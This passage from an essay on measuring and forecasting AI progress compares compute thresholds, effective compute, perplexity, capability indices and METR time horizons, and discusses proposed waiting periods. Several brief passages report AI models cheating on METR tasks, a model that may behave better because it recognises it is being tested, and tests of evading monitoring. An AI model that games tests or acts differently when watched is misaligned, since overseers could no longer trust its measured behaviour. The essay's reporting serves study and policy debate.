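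Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a lower compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes it trains more efficiently. Anthropic doesn't know its rivals' figures, though, and outsiders can't check this. But a lower threshold also covers many unremarkable models. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list already included three video generators and several language models far from the frontier.

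### Effective compute

One response to algorithmic progress is to count it. A model's effective compute is the amount of compute that developers would have needed to match it with the methods of some reference year:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Effective compute is *A* × *C*, where *C* is the actual training compute and *A* is how many times more efficient the new methods are than the old ones. If developers in 2025 needed only a tenth of the arithmetic to get the same result as in 2022, then *A* is 10, and a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

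*A* depends heavily on which improvements it includes. GPT-5 took about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques reduced the pre-training compute needed by roughly a factor of ten. The third row of the table assumes that pre-training methods also became three times as efficient each year in the three years after GPT-4's training, and that the two savings multiply.

| What is included | GPT-5 as a multiple of GPT-4 | Version steps, at a hundredfold per step |
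|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Arithmetic and post-training savings | 25 | 0.7 |
| Both of these and better pre-training | 675 | 1.4 |

GPT-5 was either a fifth of a traditional version step or almost one and a half, depending on the measure. Effective compute probably tracks capability better than a count of FLOP does, but it is harder to measure. Anyone with the developer's records could count the FLOP, whereas estimating the algorithmic efficiency factor *A* requires comparisons with old methods that nobody has run at modern scale, and the answer can differ between coding and essay writing. Some of the efficiency gains may also overlap, in which case multiplying them counts the same improvement twice.

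Yudkowsky's proposal to keep lowering the compute ceiling amounts to a fixed limit on effective compute. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP has to fall to about 10²⁵ within two years to cover the same models. Anthropic has proposed a cut of this size, but a single cut will also go out of date as methods improve.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers compare models by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pre-training loss (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). This avoids estimating *A*, because a model that predicts text better has a lower loss whether the improvement came from more compute or better methods. Developers can measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as a benchmark score. Pachocki wants laboratories to agree on limits that they won't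 cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the idea but saw two obvious problems: loss covers only pre-training, and scores depend on the test text and on how each model splits text into tokens. Figures from different companies therefore can't be compared directly. Anthropic's figure for Claude 1, from March 2023, is 0.313, and OpenAI's figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761. Taken at face value, these would make Claude 1 far better than a model released more than three and a half years later.

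Even within one company, loss and capability have moved at different speeds. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more useful over that period. METR found that OpenAI's loss began to fall about 4 to 10 times faster in 2026, as 机器之心 reports, but the capability index did not speed up nearly as much.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but doubts that it would keep working as a limit. A developer could make its model's loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how training winds down near the end and then recovering the performance in reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, but lowering a capability score is harder because the company has to make its product worse or lie about it.

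Kaplan also worries that a cap on pre-training would push companies towards very heavy reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he thinks could be less safe. In Anthropic's automated tests of four models that went through post-training together, the smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 for misaligned behaviour and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, where lower is better. He admits that the evidence is preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it detected that it was being tested.

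### How compute forecasts have fared

Forecasts of training compute have been reasonably accurate for the industry's largest training run but poor for particular companies and products. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, training compute grew about 4.4-fold a year. Someone who extended this trend when GPT-4 came out would have expected the largest run to reach about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released that month, used 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a third more.

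The same trend would have given GPT-5 about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2025, 14 times Epoch AI's estimate of what it used.

Inflection fell even further short. In 2023 it talked of having 100 times GPT-4's compute within 18 months, or about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest Inflection models on Epoch AI's list were trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP, half a percent of that.

Grok-3 is a single case, so it doesn't prove that the trend will continue. The person who predicted its training compute so accurately would still have had a poor idea of which company's models would be most capable in 2026.

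### Capability thresholds

Companies' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, one way a model can reach "critical" capability in cybersecurity is by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. This criterion is the same whether the model is called GPT-5.9 or GPT-7, and whether its training took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

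A capability threshold is much closer than a compute threshold to what people are worried about, but it is hard to check. OpenAI's early tests of Astra in August 2026 could not rule out critical cyber capability, which is a less definite result than a count of FLOP. Levels such as "high" and "critical" are only ordinal, so forecasters can't extrapolate from them. The company that trains the model also writes the definitions, runs most of the tests and can revise the framework.

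Capability thresholds can also include version names. In the same version of the framework, one sign of "critical" self-improvement is that AI produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The example of a generational improvement is the step from o1 to o3. Both models exist, so this is a better yardstick than "from GPT-7 to GPT-8". The step was 6.5 points on AECI. But there were two different o3 models, so even this example needs a date to show which one is meant.

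### Amodei's waiting period

A proposal to slow AI down raises the same measurement problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines laws to prevent AI models from building ever better successors without human understanding or control. One proposed law would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve future ones. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the essay, lists a further proposal to block the training or deployment of models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

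"Significantly greater" needs both a measure and a baseline. A version number would be hopeless as the measure, since a company could avoid waiting by calling its model 5.3 instead of 6. Compute would miss the Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. A capability index looks more promising, and 机器之心 gives enough of Anthropic's scores to try one out:

| Model | Month in 2026 | AECI score |
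|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August | 174.6 |
| Internal model | August | 175.8 |
| Internal model | September | 181.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | November | 179.4 |
| Internal model | November | 186.3 |

Suppose the law required a wait for any gain of at least 5 points. Fable 5.1 gained 4.7 points over Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 gained 4.8 over Fable 5.1. If regulators compared each model with its predecessor, neither would require a wait, although the total gain of 9.5 points is larger than the step from o1 to o3. The baseline also matters for internal models. November's model is only 4.5 points above September's internal model, but it would require a wait if regulators compared it with Fable 5.2, the best model on sale, because that gain is 6.9 points.

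Regulators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period, so that small gains add up across releases. They would also have to decide who runs the tests and at what settings. Anthropic calculates AECI itself, and it tested its own models in their best internal configuration but tested OpenAI's models in the form available to the public.

On 30 November, Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity but hadn't named a concrete metric. Four days later, Kaplan's post proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The research speedup is probably closest to the purpose of the waiting period, because a model could gain 5 points on a capability index by getting better at law and medicine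 without becoming any more useful for building its successor.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for itself, with a different trigger. The wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", according to the passage quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). This wording sets no minimum gain, so it should cover small improvements. But it isn't obvious whether the frontier is Anthropic's own or the whole industry's. If OpenAI had a stronger model, a new Claude could be Anthropic's best by a wide margin without advancing the industry's frontier.

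Olle Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, calculates that a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude would add only 84 days, assuming Anthropic could no longer stop its AI after six more generations. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, instead use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project and find that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model they have already deployed, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

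Häggström's estimate uses a generation of Claude as its unit, and Anthropic decides how large a generation is. His method would give 168 days if the company made the same progress in twelve smaller steps, but 42 days if it took three larger ones. A fixed wait per model therefore gives a company a reason to train fewer models with bigger jumps, which would leave safety researchers less chance to learn from each model before the next arrives.

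## Benchmark scores and task time horizons as units

A forecast or legal limit stated in training compute misses much of what better algorithms and post-training add. Researchers can capture these gains by measuring what models can do, using scores on single benchmarks, indices that combine many benchmarks, or task time horizons. All three track capability better than version numbers do. But they all depend on tests that researchers replace when they stop being useful, so the unit may have changed by the time anyone checks the forecast.

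### Scores on a single benchmark

Researchers adopt a benchmark as "a shared framework for comparing AI models" (*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model gets right. HumanEval has 164 problems, so each correct solution adds about 0.6 percentage points.

A benchmark score is a good unit for counting correct answers but a worse one for measuring ability, because tasks differ in difficulty and scores have a floor and a ceiling. Guessing every answer on a four-option test such as MMLU yields about 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

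A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so high that it no longer separates them. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and said the model "saturates" all three. A forecast of the top FrontierMath score in 2028 would now be almost useless, because forecasters already know roughly what it will be.

Scores can also rise because a model's training data included the test questions, in which case the score partly measures memory. Researchers call this contamination. Keeping the questions secret helps, but it also stops outsiders from checking them for errors. When researchers find errors and correct the test, they change the unit. OpenAI's 98% is for the second version of FrontierMath Tier 4, so anyone who made a forecast about the first version needs a rule for which version counts.

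Outside researchers write most of these tests, so developers have less control over them than over product names. But developers choose how to run the model and which results to advertise. OpenAI highlighted GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while the benchmark's standard set-up gave 62.7%. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) also notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work, although the company had just announced the "AGI era".

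A benchmark is most useful to forecasters when it is new and hard. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often people judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark still separates the best models clearly, and their ranking does not follow their version numbers.

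The benchmark will also be useful only for a limited time. Its top score rose about 39 points in 13 months, or about three points a month. At that rate, it would reach 100% in about 20 months, and the benchmark would stop being informative some time before that.

### Joining benchmarks into an index

One way round saturation is to replace each test as it wears out and work out how the old and new scores relate. Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method described by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that each model has a single level of capability, *C*, and each benchmark a single difficulty, *D*, on the same scale. The predicted score is

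score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope *α* controls how quickly the score rises with capability, and depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Suppose these two models and a later one at 3.30 all take two tests. The tests are invented, with difficulties of 2 and 3 and a slope of 3:

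| Test | GPT-4 (1.60) | GPT-5 (2.65) | Later model (3.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier test (difficulty 2) | 23% | 88% | 98% |
| Harder test (difficulty 3) | 1% | 26% | 71% |

After GPT-5, progress seems to slow sharply on the easier test, from a gain of 65 points to one of 10, but seems to speed up on the harder test. The formula produces both patterns from the same capabilities, which rose by 1.05 and then by 0.65.

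Researchers know the scores and have to estimate the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties from them. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero and adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both of their tests, because those models' scores can be used to estimate how much harder one test is than the other.

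Each additional point on such an index multiplies the odds of success on a given test by the same factor. In the example, going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 23 on both tests, even though the percentages rise by very different amounts. If the formula is right, the index is therefore an interval scale in Stevens's sense.

The scale for capability and difficulty has an arbitrary zero, so it isn't a ratio scale. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling both and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore fix one old benchmark, WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales the numbers again for its public index. Readers can compare GPT-6 Astra's 4-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol with other gaps on the index, but calling Astra 2% more capable would be meaningless.

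Few people have any intuition for odds ratios, so Ho and colleagues suggest two translations. The first is a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump", by which measure o1-mini was half a jump better than GPT-4. This uses product names in a legitimate way, since both models exist and have scores, but the researchers admit that it's hard to imagine what a model two jumps ahead could do. The second converts capability into a time horizon:

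horizon in minutes = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

GPT-5's capability estimate corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours, while METR originally measured 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit increase in estimated capability. Across models, the capability estimates explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with typically 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

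### When the index is refitted

All the estimates depend on one another, so adding new results can change the score of a model that nobody has retested. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any models have done well on them yet.

Suppose the harder test in the example turns out to have a difficulty of 2.8 instead of 3. A model that scored 26% on that test and has no other results would drop from 2.65 to 2.45. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, so this drop equals more than four months of progress, even though the model's answers are the same. Most models have results on several tests, which makes such changes smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

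A question such as "Will any model score 175 by the end of 2027?" therefore needs to specify which version of the index counts. The simplest solution is to ask about the gap between a new model and a named old one, with both scores taken from the same fit. A shift of the whole scale doesn't affect this gap, though changes in the slopes can still stretch it somewhat.

Assuming that a model has a single level of capability causes other errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, probably because Anthropic concentrates on programming. A model can also lead the overall index but trail in software engineering, as Lee found for GPT-6 Astra.

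High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

### How METR measures a time horizon

An index gives a number that needs translating. METR's time horizon comes in minutes and hours, which everyone already understands. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) praises it for putting very different tasks into "a common currency". METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and has revised it since, but the main steps are the same:

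1. **Choosing tasks.** METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark as passed or failed. There were 170 at first and 228 from January 2026. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest just under 30 hours.
2. **Timing people.** METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29% of the tasks it has no usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.
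3. **Testing the model.** The model attempts each task several times, usually six or eight. Reviewers look for cheating and normally count it as failure.
4. **Fitting a curve.** METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. **Reading off the horizon.** The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve in step 4 can be written as

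*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)ᵝ)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 1. It has an 80% chance on a half-hour task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5 the gap was wider, 25 minutes against 2 hours 17 minutes.

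Thomas Kwa, who helped create the task time horizon measure, writes in a note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision. Some also mistake it for the length of time a model can work alone.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. METR reports that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knows which third a job belongs to can predict the outcome much better than one who knows only the horizon.

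### Revisions to the trend

METR first reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The estimate depends on which models and which tasks go into it, as METR showed when it introduced the larger set of tasks:

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
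| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. The two figures in the first row match partly because METR had to reuse its old results for the earliest models. In the other rows, the new tasks make progress look faster.

METR's larger task set lowered its time horizon estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell by 35%. The estimated increase from GPT-4 to GPT-5 went from 26-fold to 61-fold, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and accepts that this slightly changes the quantity it is estimating. It considers the larger set an improvement, and it probably is, but a forecaster who used the old estimates was predicting a somewhat different quantity.

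By November 2026 the best models' horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year, according to Faisal's account of METR's latest results. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January revision, had already described progress at about that pace, up from roughly threefold per year before 2024. The post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending, but the November figures showed no sign of one.

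### The top of the scale

The latest horizons are far less certain than the trend. These are METR's estimates for three strong models of the past year:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out attempts with cheating | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
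| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as success | Over 270 h | None given |

The last three rows come from METR (2026) and describe the same model on the same tasks. METR's standard rule gives 11.3 hours, but METR regards none of the three figures as a robust measurement. The upper end of one interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR relied instead on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

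METR no longer had enough hard tasks to measure the strongest models well. The January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on only five of them. When a model succeeds on nearly all the tasks, there is little data to determine where its fitted curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR began to warn that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Near this limit, better results on easy tasks can shorten a model's estimated horizon (METR 2026). When an analyst at METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the model's curve, which pushed the 50% point out to longer tasks, and removing them made the curve steeper. METR also tried other reasonable curves for the same model, and their 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5.

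A few tasks can matter just as much. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop could mean that the model was trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it was not, and METR believes the high scores are genuine. Most of the difference came from a few tasks that involve optimising machine-learning code, which Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

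Until March 2026, METR's calculations mistakenly included an unnecessary term that raised its time horizon estimates for recent models by as much as a quarter. A forecast resolved using those estimates in February could have come out differently after the correction in March.

The November update added longer tasks and others that have no simple right answer. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their title, which describes capabilities as both improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure".

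### Criticism of the tasks and the human times

Even with unlimited tasks, the horizon would depend on the people METR timed. In METR's analysis, 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. METR's tentative correction for this noise lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

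ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. If METR's testers all take twice as long as good engineers, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time is the same.

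This robustness would not hold if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, because the error would then grow with task difficulty and bend the trend. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this.

Measured time horizons also depend on how motivated the human testers are. According to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, METR has acknowledged that its testers had weak incentives. The post defines the horizon as the task length at which the AI's success rate equals that of humans. The figure in the title is so large because Claude had more or less caught up with METR's testers. If properly motivated people did twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be 36 minutes. Under that assumption, the estimated date at which AI matches humans moves much less, from early to late 2026.

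Critics also object to the kind of task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks unrealistic and the research flawed. METR accepts that its results don't show AI can do whole jobs. It compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. In follow-up studies, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. It also found that AI succeeded much less often when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

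Automatic marking may also overstate recent models' abilities. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether an answer is right, so developers have made the fastest progress on tasks like METR's. The open-ended tasks in the November update gave some evidence of this. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

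A developer could deliberately raise its models' time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, many of them cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning jobs that companies already train for. Solving one or two more would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. The post doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately, but if a company trains hard on such tasks because customers want them, its models' horizons will overstate their progress elsewhere.

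METR is independent, but it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's help. It examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication. METR changed none of its conclusions in response, but it warns readers not to treat this arrangement as formal oversight. It also skips some models. It still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 in September 2026, so no one could have settled a forecast of it.

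The most serious statistical objection is that equal multiples of time are not equal steps in difficulty, as Nguyen and Fithian found for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes. But when they estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into time, the results almost matched METR's published horizons after rescaling. METR's straight-line method may therefore have accidentally produced a decent capability index, labeled in hours. Nguyen and Fithian warn, however, that longer tasks could bring new flat or steep stretches in the relationship between time and difficulty, which nobody can predict from the present ones.

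### How forecasts in these units have fared

Some forecasts of benchmark scores have been very bad. In August 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The median forecast for the best score by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 12.7%. The actual score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting* (2022). The forecasters had not expected models to get half the problems right until about 2025, so they were off by roughly three years, whereas the worst of the median forecasts for GPT-5's release was off by 11 months. They did better on MMLU, with a forecast of 57.1% against a result of 67.5%.

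Expert knowledge helped only a little in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while specialists gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Other forecasters instead overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, predicted that models would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that August. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the best score was then about 75%, up from around 64% when the scenario came out. So models had made about half the predicted gain.

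The scenario's time horizons were further off. Another commenter read its curve as giving a horizon of four hours at 80% success for the end of 2025. At that success rate, GPT-5 reached 25 minutes in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached a little over an hour in February 2026. ryan_greenblatt had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025 was a real possibility if progress was very fast. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about a quarter of that.

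By late 2026, most forecasts of time horizons looked too low. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours, and Astra had roughly reached 40 hours by September.

The accuracy of an extrapolated time horizon depended on the growth rate the forecaster chose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives o3, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. If that horizon doubled every 196 days, it would reach 11 hours by the launch of GPT-6 Astra. If it doubled every 109 days, the rate METR later calculated for models since 2024, it would reach about 45 hours, close to the reported work week. Both rates came from the same tasks, and a forecaster in 2025 had to guess whether the recent acceleration would last.

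The index did better, though this is only one case. Starting from GPT-5's score, 13 months of growth at Ho and colleagues' rate of 0.55 units a year implies a horizon of about 27 hours at Astra's launch. Their confidence interval for the rate gives a range of 18 to 43 hours, which includes 40. They also projected a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028. In its original paper, METR predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years, by early 2030. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass a working month of 167 hours in about April 2027.

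A horizon forecast can also fail in the same way as a forecast about a product name, when the outcome depends on how someone defines a term. For example, the forecast "GPT-5.6 Sol will have a horizon of at least 24 hours" is false if attempts that involve cheating count as failures and true if METR leaves them out. This is no better than a bet on whether a model called GPT-5.5 counts as GPT-6. A horizon is also harder to check than a product name, which anyone can read on a website.

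The largest errors appear when people use horizons to predict ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents had completed about 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. That suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on that work, while the company's best public model at the time had a horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks.

The gap is even wider at 80% success. Naam converted scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR horizons and got 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September, which is 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's own work. Part of the gap may come from the conversion, since he extrapolated from one measure to another and then beyond the range METR trusts. But even if his estimate were off by a factor of ten, most readers would still have the wrong idea of what they could safely delegate.

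Forecasters could at least measure most of these errors. The MATH forecasters had underestimated the score by 38 points, and those who followed the seven-month trend could see that the doubling time had shortened. Someone who wrongly predicted that GPT-5 would be released in 2024 could not tell from the release date whether AI had progressed more slowly than expected or OpenAI had saved the name for a later model.

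The table rates each unit on the four requirements. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that a forecaster specifies the version of the test and the model's settings:

| Unit | Refers to something fixed | Steps of known size | Outside the developer's control | Tracks what AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version number | Poor: refers to nothing before launch, and the model can change afterwards | Poor: order at best | Poor: the company picks it | Weak |
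| Training compute | Good: a FLOP never changes | Good: a ratio scale | Fair: companies can't rename it, but keep it secret | Weak: misses better methods and post-training |
| Single benchmark | Good until someone revises the test | Poor near the top and bottom | Fair: companies choose the set-up and can train for the test | Good for a narrow skill, until saturation |
| Capability index | Fair: refitting moves old scores | Fair: equal steps if the formula holds | Fair: harder to game than one test | Good on tests, less so at work |
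| Time horizon | Fair: new tasks change old estimates | Fair: known multiples of time, but unequal steps in difficulty | Fair: METR does the measuring but depends on access | Good for software tasks it can mark automatically, poor for messy work |

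## Restating a version-based forecast in measurable terms

Every available measure has faults, so a forecaster has to pick the one that suits the claim. "The next GPT will be able to do research" could be about a date, an amount of training, a level of ability or a product on sale. Rewriting it takes four steps:

1. Decide what the name stands for in the claim.
2. Choose a measure for that.
3. Set a threshold and a date.
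4. Write resolution criteria that give the same answer whatever companies call their models.

The first step matters most, because the same sentence can turn into quite different forecasts:

| What "the next GPT" stands for | The claim without the name |
|---|---|
| A date | Some AI system will be able to do research by the end of 2027 |
| An amount of compute | A model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP will be able to do research |
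| A level of ability | The first AI that can finish a month-long programming project will also be able to do research |
| Public access | By the end of 2027, ordinary subscribers will have an AI that can do research |

If a company builds an AI researcher in 2027 and keeps it for its own staff, the first claim is true and the last is false. People who argue about "the next GPT" may have different rows in mind.

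"Research" is as vague as the name. A good threshold is one that informed people are unsure about. OpenAI's agents already completed about 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, so asking whether AI will manage half of such tasks would be too easy. Week-long tasks are a better choice. If the speaker meant a date, the question might be:

> Before 1 January 2028, will an AI system complete at least half of a set of 40 AI research tasks that each take an experienced researcher about a week? A panel with no ties to the developer chooses the tasks in advance and judges the results without knowing who or what produced them. Nobody may help the system once it has started, and it may use up to $5,000 of computing per task. It can come from any company, under any name, and does not have to be on sale.

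The cost limit is there because a model's results depend on how long it reasons. Including unreleased systems means the answer doesn't depend on the launch date, but a company could then pass the test in private without telling anyone. If nobody pays for the test, the question should be void, because resolving it as No would make a lack of funding look like a lack of ability.

### Forecasts with one measurable half

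A forecaster can replace a version name with a precise number and still leave the rest of the forecast vague. Pachocki, who wants developers to compare models by log-perplexity (lower is better), predicted "further transformative capabilities" once models reach about 0.68 to 0.70. Kanchwala writes in *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set, and that a model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics.

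It is easy to estimate when the measurable half of this forecast would come true. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 in November 2026. OpenAI's released models would reach 0.70 in about April 2027 at the faster rate, or about August 2029 at the slower rate. The faster rate is based on models from less than a year, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

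The other half of the forecast has no threshold. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Almost any impressive result in 2027 could therefore count as a success. To make this half testable, Pachocki would have to name at least one ability that models above 0.70 lack.

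The number also needs a definition that works across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, with a loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so only the second would have fallen below the 0.68 mark. Resolution criteria should measure loss per character on a named test set, or apply to only one company.

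### "Scaling will slow down after GPT-5"

The Effective Altruism Forum post on scaling, apparently from 2024, makes a serious argument that depends on a version name. Its author gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of GPUs used to train the best models would slow significantly directly after GPT-5. The argument runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 needed about 15,000 to 25,000 GPUs, which draw 15 to 25 megawatts.
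2. GPT-5 will need about ten times as many, or roughly 250 megawatts. That is more than the largest existing data centre can supply.
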